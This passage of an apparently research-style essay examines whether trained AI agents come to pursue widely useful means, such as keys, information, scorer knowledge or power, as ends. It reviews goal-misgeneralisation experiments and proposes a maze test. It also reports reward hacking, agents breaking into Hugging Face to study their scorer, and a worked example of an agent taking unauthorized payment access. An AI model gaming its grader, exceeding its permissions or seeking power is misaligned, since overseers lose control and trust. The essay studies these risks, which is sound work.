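This also makes the example of air less puzzling. People don't treasure air, but they panic very soon after losing it. They seem to have inherited a horror of being without it, which gives them no reason to stockpile it.

### Which route does AI training resemble?

Training an AI system resembles both a lifetime of learning and evolution. It resembles a lifetime because rewards repeatedly change a single learner, and what counts as a reward is already settled from outside, by evolution for animals and by developers for AI systems. It resembles evolution because, once the developers stop changing the weights, the system starts each new task with the tendencies training gave it, as an animal is born with instincts. In this second comparison, each task is like a lifetime. A language model can adapt to the task by using what it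 reads there, but it loses that adaptation when the task ends unless some record is stored.

Developers also conduct an outer search. They compare versions of a system, discard some and change what they reward, much as Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions. If a system is slow to learn a long task, they may add a reward for an intermediate step, such as picking up a key that will later open a door. This serves the same purpose as the penalty for thirst, and training then rewards the means directly. The system may well come to seek keys even where there is no door, though, as Turner argued, it need not come to want the reward itself.

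Heylighen also compares reinforcement with evolution, since both keep what succeeds and discard what fails. But he argues that organisms evolved a drive to dominate because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. In his terms, AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". He sees nothing in their training that would make them want power, and he worries more that they will flatter their users.

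Heylighen has a point about dominance, because an AI system doesn't have to find its own electricity or outcompete rivals to reproduce. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation much closer to natural selection, in which agents hunt for food, have offspring that inherit their reward functions, and die at rates that depend on their age and energy. Nobody scores the agents, and the researchers expected rewards to spread if they helped a population grow. If developers let AI systems multiply in this way, Heylighen's reassurance would no longer apply.

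But his argument doesn't rule out that AI systems will come to value other widely useful means, or even power as a way of getting things done. Singh and colleagues selected only for eating, and the winning learner still had a reason to avoid thirst for its own sake. Selecting AI systems only for usefulness could likewise favour ones that value some means in itself, if the means helps with most tasks and the systems are bad at working out when it does. They may also pick up human desires from their training text. Heylighen is right that nobody has to give an AI system a survival instinct, but the learner on the grid had a reason to avoid thirst for its own sake without having one.

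## Do artificial agents trained on varied tasks come to pursue the means?

Singh and colleagues' learner avoided thirst for its own sake because its reward function penalised thirst. Developers often reward only the result they want and leave the agent to discover the means. If the agent then keeps pursuing a means where it is useless, training has produced something like an end that its developers did not specify.

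AI researchers study this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal in new situations that matched the intended one only in training. In one example, an agent learned a video game in which the goal was to reach a coin. The coin always lay at the far right of the level, so running right always led to it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the far right and often skipped the coin.

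### Surplus keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who reported the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tested a plainer case of a means. They built a maze containing keys and chests, following a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key, which uses up the key. It is rewarded for each chest it opens but not for collecting keys.

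The agent trained in a game with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. It was then tested with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes even tried to collect the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the game, leaving chests unopened. An agent that pursued only chests would have had no reason to do this, unless it mistook the displayed keys for more keys it could collect.

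Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because this happens more often than opening chests. Collecting every key also wasted no time in training, because there were no spare keys. Even in the test, the training rule would have penalized detours only slightly, since it discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. A 20-step detour makes a chest worth only 2% less.

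This is close to a persistence test, since the agent still pursued the surplus keys when they were useless. But it had never met a useless key before and received no training on the new levels, so it was as uninformed as Balleine's rats. The result doesn't show that the agent would have kept collecting keys if it had learned that the surplus ones were useless.

### Shields without monsters

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave some of their agents the experience that the key collectors lacked. Their agents moved around a 14-by-14 grid that began with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earned 1 point. Running into a monster cost 1 point unless the agent held a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappeared. The best strategy was to collect shields while monsters remained and apples once they were gone.

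Some agents trained on games of 25 steps, and others on games of 100 or 200. The 25-step games almost always ended with monsters left. The researchers then tested all the agents on 200-step games, in which they often destroyed every monster early. The agents from the short games kept collecting shields after that and ate fewer apples. The agents from the longer games picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random, so probably by accident.

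The difference was one of degree, because the agents from the short games did turn partly to apples. They may have been acting sensibly on what they had learned. An agent that has hardly ever seen the monsters gone can't tell whether they will come back, and a shield would protect it if they did. The longer games would have taught it that it didn't need that protection. So the experiment shows that a little experience can remove the behaviour, but not whether the shields had been an end or a precaution.

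Another of Shah and colleagues' cases comes closer to ruling out ignorance. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, so following the partner was a means to the reward. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always went in a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than if it had moved at random, although it could see that it was losing points. But following had never failed in training, so the agent had no practice in treating lost points as a reason to stop.

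Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, so the examples show that it can happen but give little idea of how often it does.

### How many useless keys does it take?

As a remedy, both 2022 papers recommended including some training situations in which the intended and unintended goals require different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. Later work on keys has measured how much of this experience an agent needs.

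In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the game with a mouse in a maze. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and surplus levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of surplus levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents on no surplus levels and on surplus levels alone. They tested every agent on surplus levels and recorded how many keys it carried on average. An average above three suggests that the agent was collecting more keys than it could use, because there were only three chests to open.

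With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, the agents mistakenly collected every key unless surplus levels made up at least about 10% of the mixture. A smaller share has little effect because the mistake then barely reduces the average reward. Suppose that an agent that collects every key loses half a chest in a surplus level and nothing elsewhere. If 1% of levels have a surplus, it loses an average of 0.005 chests per level, so training does very little to correct the mistake.

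Minimax-regret training gives the mistake more weight. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between its score and the best possible score. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the regret is large, and the agent trains on those. In the example, the adversary would keep choosing surplus levels, where the regret is 0.5, over ordinary ones, where it is 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst regret is within some small margin of the lowest attainable will score within that margin of the best possible on any mixture of the same levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal can still count as nearly optimal if surplus levels are rare enough.

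The adversary stores levels with high regret, and the more advanced version also makes altered copies of them. When that version was given the best possible score for each level, it prevented the problem at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. A program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests to find the best score for each level.

Nobody could calculate the best possible score for most real tasks. When the adversary instead estimated it from the agent's highest score so far, the advanced version did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom do well by luck on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated both the best possible score and the regret on those levels.

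Judging by the 10% figure, the agents probably learned when to stop collecting keys rather than to value keys a little less everywhere, as one would expect of agents that want keys only as a means. In the small model of breadth, a resource that is useful in 90 situations and useless in 10 still has a weight of n / (1 + n + m) = 0.89, so the useless tenth should hardly matter. But the model's learner can't recognise a useless situation in advance, whereas these agents could see how many keys and chests there were.

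### One reward at a time

None of these experiments tests the breadth hypothesis. The researchers varied how often the means was useless, and found that this matters a great deal, but they did not vary how many ends it served. Keys only opened chests, and shields only stopped monsters. The keys were useful in many mazes, which is a kind of breadth in Rigoli's sense, but there was no second resource, useful in fewer mazes, to compare them with.

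The experiments show that an agent can come to pursue a means that has only one use, as Parkinson and colleagues' rats did. The problem persists in newer systems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) picked up a useless key in 17% of attempts.

An agent can also come to pursue a means because its reward includes that means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines systems that infer what people want from what they choose. If Alice chooses vegetables, her assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she likes them or eats them for her health. Common methods do not separate the two, and the paper gives a simple example in which an agent trained to treat a means as an end produces very bad outcomes. The breadth hypothesis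 does not involve rewarding the means directly, so an experiment testing it must never reward the means.

### Agents with many goals

An experiment can vary how many ends a resource serves only if the agent learns more than one task. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the most ambitious attempts so far to train agents on many tasks. The DeepMind team built XLand, a 3D world of automatically generated games. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or seeing an opponent. The agent sees its own goal but neither its reward nor the other players' goals. After training on 700,000 games, one agent did well at some it had never played, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

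Changing the goal from game to game removes the crudest mistakes. An agent that always ran to purple spheres would fail whenever the goal was something else, so it has to take account of its goal. Anything it still does regardless of the goal probably helps with most goals, so such behaviour is the place to look if the breadth hypothesis is right. Stooke and colleagues observed that, whatever the goal, their agents experimented until they recognised that they had reached a rewarding state, and sought out other players to see what those players were doing.

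The agents may not have come to want information for its own sake, because knowing what an opponent is trying to do is nearly always useful in a game where the opponent's goal is hidden. To test for persistence, researchers could seal the other player behind a wall, where it could neither help nor interfere, and see whether the agent still went to look. The agent would need to have met sealed players before, or it would be in the same position as the key collectors.

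The newest comparable work uses much simpler agents and much better measurements. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some trained on one object, and others went on to train on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 games with each.

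The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

What the agents had learned to value early also survived later training. If both training objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second, and they valued the second object's other feature less. Brown and Young explain this with a model inspired by Rescorla's work on animal learning. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose training continues until the target object is worth 1, and each correction is shared equally between its colour and its shape:

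| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning to find red crosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After then learning to find red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the agent turns to red diamonds, red is already worth 0.50, so only another 0.50 remains to be shared. Red ends up with the most value because it was part of both goals. The same mechanism appears in the small model of breadth, so Brown and Young's result is the best evidence so far that this mechanism operates in trained neural networks.

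But red was part of what the agents were looking for, not a way of getting it. The agents also had only two goals, which they learned one after the other, with no signal showing which goal currently counted. Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence of goals, though the many similar sequences partly make up for this.

They also found that agents whose training objects had more distinct features went on to pursue a wider range of objects. XLand's agents, by contrast, had to be more discriminating because their goal kept changing. Whether varied training teaches an agent to pursue more things or to check what it needs may depend on whether the agent can see its current goal.

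### An experiment that would decide

The experiment proposed here would properly test the breadth hypothesis by combining methods from existing studies. It would use Abdel Sadek and colleagues' control over useless resources, XLand's visible goals, and Brown and Young's measure of preference.

The agents would play in mazes that contain shops and blue and orange coins. At the start of each game, the agent sees which good will earn a reward. Each good is worth 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and coins earn nothing. Orange coins buy only one kind of good. Blue coins buy one, three or ten other kinds, depending on the version of the experiment. Games that need blue coins are as common as games that need orange ones, and the distances are the same on average, so both colours lead to reward equally often. The researchers would swap the colours for half of the agents, so that a preference for blue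 itself could not explain the result. DeFulio and colleagues could not rule out a preference for white lights, because the broad token was white for every pigeon.

The researchers would also vary the share of games in which the good is in the open and neither coin is useful, setting it at 0%, 1%, 10% or 50%. Half of the versions would include games with shops but no coins, in which the agent gets nothing, to test the small model's prediction that experience with such games removes most of the advantage of breadth.

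That makes 24 versions, or 240 agents with ten trained on each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about an hour on one high-end graphics processor for a training run on keys and chests. Even if these games took several times as long to learn, the whole experiment would take about as much computing time as their main one, which used 1,200 processor hours.

After training, the researchers would freeze the weights and run the persistence test in mazes no agent has seen, with a good no agent has had to find. The good lies in the open and every shop is shuttered. To teach the agents what the shutters mean, the researchers would have trained them all with a third coin, green, and with shops that were sometimes shuttered. An agent that ignores green coins when the shops are shuttered evidently understands the shutters. If it still picks up a blue coin and carries it to a shuttered shop, it has failed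 to apply that understanding to blue coins. If it picks up the blue coin and walks straight to the good, it does not seem to be trying to buy anything.

The length of the detour an agent will make for a useless coin shows how much it values the coin. Suppose agents pick up a blue coin half the time when it lies eight steps off their route, and an orange coin half the time when it lies three steps off. The return trips take 16 and 6 steps, so the coins are worth about 0.16 and 0.06, compared with 1 for the good. These numbers correspond to the value of 2 that the fridge acquired in its own right in Rigoli's example. The researchers could also place one coin of each colour at equal distances and see which the agent takes.

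The new-action test is harder to run, because an agent with frozen weights can't learn a new action. The researchers could let training resume in a room containing only a button that produces a blue coin. Many training methods, including the one behind all the maze experiments above, adjust an agent's actions using its value estimates as well as its rewards. A high value estimate for holding a blue coin can therefore be enough to strengthen button-pressing, as the cue strengthened lever-pressing in Parkinson and colleagues' rats. The effect should fade as the estimate falls, and the number of presses before it fades would be a second measure.

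An agent may not pursue the states with the highest value estimates, though, so its value estimates and actions need to be measured separately. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's value estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. But when they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials.

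The rival explanations make different predictions about the useless coins in the test:

| Explanation | Which coins do agents take more often? | As blue coins buy more kinds of good | As useless games become more common in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Blue | The preference for blue grows | Agents take fewer coins, but still more blue than orange |
| Frequency of reward | Both equally | Nothing changes | Agents take fewer of both, equally |
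| Unique link between means and goal | Orange | The preference for orange grows | No clear prediction |
| Varied goals teach planning | Hardly any of either | Agents take even fewer of both | Agents soon take coins only by accident |

The unique-link prediction comes from Kruglanski and colleagues' theory of why people enjoy activities, and applying it to maze agents is a stretch. The table includes it because it is the only explanation under which breadth would make a means less likely to become an end.

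The planning explanation may well be right, since an agent that buys ten kinds of good has to check its goal before every purchase. If so, varied goals might protect agents against the mistakes the key collectors made, even though each means serves more ends.

Ten agents per version would be enough to detect a strong preference. If the agents had no preference, at least nine out of ten would favour blue only about 1% of the time. With 24 versions, though, the chance of at least one producing this result by luck would be roughly one in four. The researchers should therefore announce in advance that the main comparison is between blue coins that buy ten kinds of good and blue coins that buy one.

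Experimenters would also have to make sure that the ten kinds of good serve as ten separate ends. If every game only requires walking to the object shown on the screen, a network may treat all ten goods as one end. Goals like XLand's might prevent this, because holding an object, standing near it and staying out of an opponent's sight require different behaviour. To test Rigoli's kind of breadth as well, another group of agents could have blue coins that buy a single good in ten very different kinds of maze.

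The agents in most of these mazes are small networks that react to what is on the screen. Breadth of usefulness is most likely to turn a means into an end in learners that plan badly, so a preference for blue coins among these agents might disappear in more capable ones. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with agents that search several moves ahead before acting. If the planning agents leave useless coins alone while the simpler agents collect the blue ones, breadth would matter mainly as a substitute for planning.

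## Which means are most widely useful to language-model agents in training?

In the proposed maze experiment, blue coins are widely useful because the researchers design them to be. Language-model agents already train on many kinds of tasks, and some means help with nearly all of them, though probably no developer planned this. If the breadth hypothesis is true of these agents, those means are the most likely to become ends.

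### What the agents practise

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the training. A developer gives the model a task and a set of actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. The model attempts the task, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces what the model did in the better ones. The grader is usually automatic, such as a program that checks whether some code works or another language model that marks the attempt against a list of criteria.

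Training began with mathematics and coding. A maths task needs only a question with a known answer, and the model can often solve it without tools. In a typical coding task, the model has to fix a fault in a software project so that failing tests pass. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes such tasks from changes that programmers proposed to public projects, and adds more than 4,500 command-line environments based on sources such as the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

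In computer use, the model operates an imitation of a real program. Barber and Denain's examples include making a summary table in a copy of Excel and finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb. The people they interviewed expect this kind of office work to grow quickly. Some developers let the model send commands to the programs instead of clicking. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 150 kinds of simulated service. The reward depends on whether the commands were valid, the database ended up in the right state, and a judge thinks the user got what they wanted.

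In browsing tasks, the model searches the web and opens pages to look for the answer to a question. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how to make these questions hard. The developers link facts in a chain and ask about the far end of it, so the model has to search more when the chain is longer or the details are vaguer.

Research tasks include scientific reasoning and small AI projects, such as training a little language model as fast as possible. Security tasks teach models to use hacking tools. *unix-ctf* (2026) generates Unix practice environments. It is named after "capture the flag" contests, in which players prove they have broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text. *KaliBench* (2026) offers automatic rewards for using the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. Developers also train agents to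 control phones, according to the overview in *ThunderSync* (2026).

How evenly developers spread training across types of task matters as much as how many types they include. Xiaomi's report lists 150,000 search tasks, 90,000 tasks from real software projects, 30,000 command-line tasks and 50,000 tasks with other tools. By the formula that gave Anna 10 and Ben 1.2, a means that helps with all four types has a practical breadth of about 3.0, out of a possible 4, while one that helps only with the two kinds of coding scores 1.6. These scores depend on how we divide up the tasks, as with the rooms full of sheep. If each of the 150 simulated services counted as a separate type, a means that helped with all of them would look far broader.

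The tasks also seem to share weights to some extent, as the simplest mechanism for the breadth hypothesis requires. Xiaomi's report shows that practice at coding improved performance on other kinds of task. But developers often train separate copies of a model and combine them afterwards. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes training one copy each for search, office-type work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including learning when not to answer).

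Suppose developers merged five such copies by averaging their weights. A change shared by all five would survive in full, while a change found in only one would shrink to a fifth. Merging would therefore favour habits that help everywhere over habits that help with one kind of task. *K2-Horizon* reports that its own merging method keeps most of what each copy gained, so narrow habits probably survive it fairly well.

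### Ten means and six kinds of task

The table below rates ten means on each kind of task. "Often" indicates that having the means, or more of it, would usually earn an agent more reward. These ratings are judgements based on how developers score such tasks, and nobody has measured them. The total counts each "often" as 1 and each "sometimes" as ½.

| Means | Coding | Computer use | Browsing | Research | Security | Maths | Total |
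|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the automatic check | Often | Often | Often | Often | Often | Often | 6 |
| Remaining time and context | Often | Often | Often | Often | Often | Sometimes | 5½ |
| Information about the environment | Often | Often | Often | Often | Often | Rarely | 5 |
| Knowing how the work is scored | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Often | Sometimes | 4½ |
| Access and permissions | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Often | Often | Rarely | 4 |
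| Saved notes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | 3½ |
| Computing power | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | 2 |
| A user's approval | Sometimes | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | 1½ |
| Money | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | 0 |
| Power over people | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | 0 |

Others could reasonably rate several of these means differently, which would change the order in the middle of the table, but the top and bottom are more secure. Passing the check comes first almost by definition, because the grader's verdict determines the reward. In coding, the agent also works towards passing, since it can often run tests itself and keep changing the code until they succeed. If Turner is right that reward strengthens only what the learner is already doing or thinking about, an agent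 that has checked thousands of times whether the tests pass has had that aim reinforced, even if it has never thought about reward.

Whether passing the check is a means depends on whose ends we consider. It is a means to working software for the developer, but in training it leads to nothing further for the agent. If agents come to want to pass checks for the sake of passing, the most direct explanation is that training rewarded passing.

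Information about the environment is a clearer case of a means, because training rewards the finished work, not gathering information. A coding agent has to learn how a project is structured before it can repair it, and a search agent does little except gather information. Maths problems are the exception, because they usually contain everything the solver needs.

Money ranks at the bottom, although agents do handle prices. The agent that finds the cheapest listing on the imitation Airbnb reports a number, but it doesn't pay the rent or keep what the user saves. Power over people is just as rare, since the only people in most of these tasks are simulated users with requests. Power over other agents does appear in training. *K2-Horizon* includes training data on handing work to subagents, which are copies or other models that do part of a job, and an agent that learns to delegate well learns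 to get things done by directing others.

User approval has a low total partly because the table leaves out ordinary conversation. Xiaomi's report describes training in which a language model grades single answers against detailed criteria for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Passing that check is close to pleasing someone, so an agent might easily learn to seek approval there and carry the habit into office tasks, where a judge also decides whether the user got what they wanted.

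### Scarce, useless or out of reach

Two other properties affect whether a widely useful means could become an end. A learner learns little about something that never runs short, as the example of air showed, and it may stop pursuing a means it has often found useless. The next table rates the same ten means on both properties, and these ratings are also judgements.

| Means | Is it scarce during a task? | Do any training tasks make seeking it useless or penalise it? |
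|---|---|---|
| Passing the automatic check | Yes, because developers choose tasks that the agent often fails | Only if developers catch the agent passing without doing the work |
| Remaining time and context | Yes, in long tasks | Yes, because the agent loses whatever is left when the task ends |
| Information about the environment | Yes | Some, such as search tasks that discourage irrelevant searches |
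| Knowing how the work is scored | Yes, when the developers hide the grader | Some, if the grader leaves nothing to exploit |
| Access and permissions | In security tasks, and sometimes in office software | Probably few, because most agents start with what they need |
| Saved notes | No | Yes, in short tasks |
| Computing power | In some research tasks | Probably few, because the agent usually can't get more |
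| A user's approval | Yes, where a judge marks the work | Some, where facts settle the result whatever the user thinks |
| Money | Hardly ever relevant | Probably few, because the agent has no way to earn it |
| Power over people | Hardly ever relevant | Probably few, because the agent has nobody to direct |

Developers deliberately keep success scarce. If every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from comparing them, and *Rufus-Air* describes discarding such groups of attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least 2–3% of attempts to succeed, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. An agent in training therefore never gets used to passing the way people get used to a predictable income.

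Context is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the transcripts of agents' work are growing fivefold each year. Mechanize expects a single attempt at a task to take around half a million tokens soon, which would nearly fill the 512,000-token context window that the models in *K2-Horizon* were trained to use. *AgentOmnia* (2026) cites *CompactionRL*, a paper on training long-running agents with context compaction, which replaces old parts of the transcript with something shorter. Such training makes good notes more valuable, because compaction can remove details the agent has not written down.

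An agent may run out of context, and may even see how much is left, but it cannot save any for the next task. If agents came to value unused context for its own sake, they would stop work early for no good reason, and training would penalise them heavily for any task they left unfinished.

Computing power is scarce mainly for the developers. Mechanize estimates that a task costs $480 each time a training run uses it, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $2,400 over five uses. The agent doesn't pay this bill and usually cannot ask for a faster machine, so it gains no experience of acquiring computing power from this expense.

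That is also why the low ratings for money and power are less reassuring than they look. A task teaches an agent not to seek a means only if the agent can seek it and gains nothing by doing so. In a maths problem without tools, the agent has no way to explore, so it never learns that exploring would be a waste. Nearly all training tasks likewise give the agent no way to seek money, so they neither reward it for collecting money nor teach it to leave money alone.

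Information is more like the keys in the mazes, which agents kept collecting unless they had met enough useless ones. Nobody has published a count of how often searching for information is useless in language-model training. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* describes rewarding some intermediate search results to discourage irrelevant searches. Long tasks also impose a small penalty, since everything the agent reads takes up context. Suppose an agent with room for 500,000 tokens reads ten files it doesn't need, at 5,000 tokens each. It uses a tenth of its room and loses reward only if it later runs out. On most tasks it wouldn't run out, so an agent could keep a strong habit of looking around without losing reward.

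Still, an agent that looks around too much does not necessarily value information for itself. These models read a description of each task before they start, and that description may contain the kind of sign that let the learner in the small model recognise a useless resource. For example, a model that reads "the answer is in the first paragraph" can stop looking after that paragraph. A model would seem to have made information an end only if it understood this and kept looking anyway.

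### Learning about the scorer

Information about how the work is scored is useful in both honest and dishonest ways. A student who knows that an exam awards marks for showing the working will show it, while a student who has a copy of the answers needn't learn anything. Developers call getting a high score without doing the task as intended "reward hacking". NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to stop models from settling on such solutions.

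Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality in a training task is robustness against reward hacking. One said that a model might look up the solution instead of working it out. The interviewees also said that graders seldom work the first time, so developers must try many versions. Any attempt that fools the grader earns the same reward as an honest success. Preventing reward hacking remained a top priority even though models had become better behaved over the previous year.

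In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This is the clearest sign so far that agents will go to great lengths for a means that ranks fairly high in the table. But understanding the scorer was still useful to an agent that wanted a passing score, so this isn't evidence that they wanted the knowledge for its own sake. The persistence test would require convincing such agents that they would get no score, then seeing whether they kept investigating.

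METR's finding also doesn't show that training on many kinds of task caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. The agents might have learned to study scorers because doing so had helped in many different tasks, as the breadth hypothesis would suggest, or because it had helped very often in one. They might also have worked it out during the task, since any capable planner trying to earn a score has a reason to consider how the scoring works.

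### Desires absorbed from text

Language models also differ from maze agents because developers train them to predict a great deal of text before they earn any reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. Xiaomi's report gives 27 trillion, including web pages and books. People wrote much of this text, and it is full of characters who want money, admiration, knowledge and power. A model that learns to predict what these characters do next may pick up some of their desires, or at least a readiness to act as if it had them.

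This makes it hard to interpret an agent that pursues a widely useful means. An agent might gather information it can't use because information helped in nearly all its training tasks, or because curious people appear throughout the text it read. If an agent hoards money, the text is the likelier source, judging by the table, because the tasks rarely reward having it. The most informative means are those that the tasks reward but people seldom crave, such as remaining context. Even these are imperfect, because the text also includes research papers and fiction about AI systems that cheat their graders or try to acquire resources.

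A model can also learn by imitating successful agents. *K2-Horizon* describes adding transcripts of agents at work well before reinforcement learning begins, and Xiaomi's report describes training its model on answers from specialised versions of itself. If one of those versions had come to value a means for its own sake, the model trained on its answers could pick up that desire without ever being rewarded for it.

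By token count, text makes up by far the larger share of training. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before its final stages, and then on about 330 billion in demonstrations, or 2% as many. Reinforcement took 4.7 days along its longest path. A short final stage can change behaviour a lot, so these figures don't settle which kind of training has more influence on what the model pursues. Brown and Young found that what their maze agents valued early survived later training, which suggests that desires from text might last. But later training can also undo earlier effects. *Rufus-Air* reports that a gain on one coding benchmark had disappeared by the final model, after two more stages of training.

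*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows how the text may matter. The researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a map of a small maze, written in symbols, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key where it was. The agent could see the whole map, so it could have worked out that the key was useless, but it still picked up the key in 17 of 100 attempts.

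About 97% of the agent's moves in these mazes were the best available. Of the rest, 75% (about 2% of all moves) took it towards the key. That 75% may overstate the agent's attraction to the key, because an aimless wrong turn would also bring it nearer fairly often.

The agent's behavior in another version of the maze is harder to explain away. Two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the agent picked up the key in 67% of attempts. An agent with no interest in the key would probably pick it up about half the time, unless it preferred that route for some other reason. The route with the key was no longer than the other, but the agent reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71% against 76%). The key may have distracted it, though a difference of that size could be chance.

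The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in games, and that this association sometimes outweighed the instruction to take the shortest route. This is plausible, and it would make the key a strange case for the breadth hypothesis. A key in a maze only opens doors, but in stories and games, keys and treasure chests lead to many good things. If such associations come from text, a language model could treat a means as widely useful without ever having used it.

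The experiment was not a clean test of persistence, though. The instructions explained at length how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door, but they never said that some keys would be useless. An agent could have taken this as a hint to collect the key in case it needed it. The researchers also ran the model at its lowest reasoning effort, so some of its detours may reflect poor planning.

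Small changes to the same mazes would separate these explanations. The researchers could tell the agent that there are no doors and that the key does nothing, then ask it a question to check that it has understood. They could also replace the word "key" with an invented word, such as "dorp", while keeping the rules the same. If agents collect useless keys but not useless dorps, the attraction comes from what they have learned to associate with the word "key". If they collect both equally, the instructions probably prompted the behaviour. Running each version at low and high reasoning effort would show how much the attraction depends on poor planning.

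To find out when in training a desire appeared, researchers need copies of the model from different stages. Developers seldom publish these, but *K2-Horizon* comes with 380 saved copies of its six models, covering every stage of training. Researchers could run the same persistence test on copies from before and after reinforcement, both for a means that most tasks reward, such as information about the environment, and for one that hardly any do, such as money. A desire for both in the earlier copy would suggest that they came from the training text or the imitated transcripts. If reinforcement then increased the desire for useless information but not for useless money, that would be the first good evidence that rewarded practice on varied tasks had caused the increase. It still wouldn't show that variety mattered more than the number of rewards, because information would also have led to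 more rewards than money.

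## What does this change in the argument that AI systems will seek power?

An agent that collected useless information for its own sake would mostly waste its users' time. One that wanted power for its own sake would be more worrying, because nobody could count on it to stop once it had enough to do its job. In the usual argument that AI systems will seek power, a capable planner seeks power because it helps with almost any end, not because the planner wants power for its own sake.

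In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished three ways AI systems could gain too much power. They might seek it as a means, seek it as an end, or get it without trying because people give it to them. He noted that most of the debate had been about power as a means.

### What a planner needs before it seeks power

The usual argument applies only to some agents. According to Ngo, the agent's ends must be large enough for more power to help with them, and the agent must pursue power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Such an agent makes long plans, judges them by their results, cares about effects far away or far in the future, and changes its plans as circumstances change. Ngo thinks intelligence alone doesn't produce these traits and training has to develop them. A system that answers questions extremely well might have none of them.

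Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of successfully booking a conference venue. Access to the company's payment system would raise this to 96%, but there is a 2% chance that somebody will notice the unauthorized access and stop the agent. If the agent cares only about the booking, it should not take the access, because its chance of success would fall to 0.98 × 0.96, or about 94%.

Now suppose the booking is worth 1 to the agent and having the access is worth 0.05 in itself. Taking the access is then worth 0.98 × (0.96 + 0.05), or about 0.99, and leaving it is worth 0.95. The agent therefore takes the access, although it has no ambition beyond the conference and hardly needs a plan.

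Ngo agrees that an AI system that wanted power as an end might seek it while lacking most of the traits he lists. But such a system would probably not gain much power, because if it takes whatever access it can get and can't plan around the people who object, they can switch it off. Wanting power as an end therefore removes some of the conditions for seeking power, but an agent still has to plan well to gain much of it.

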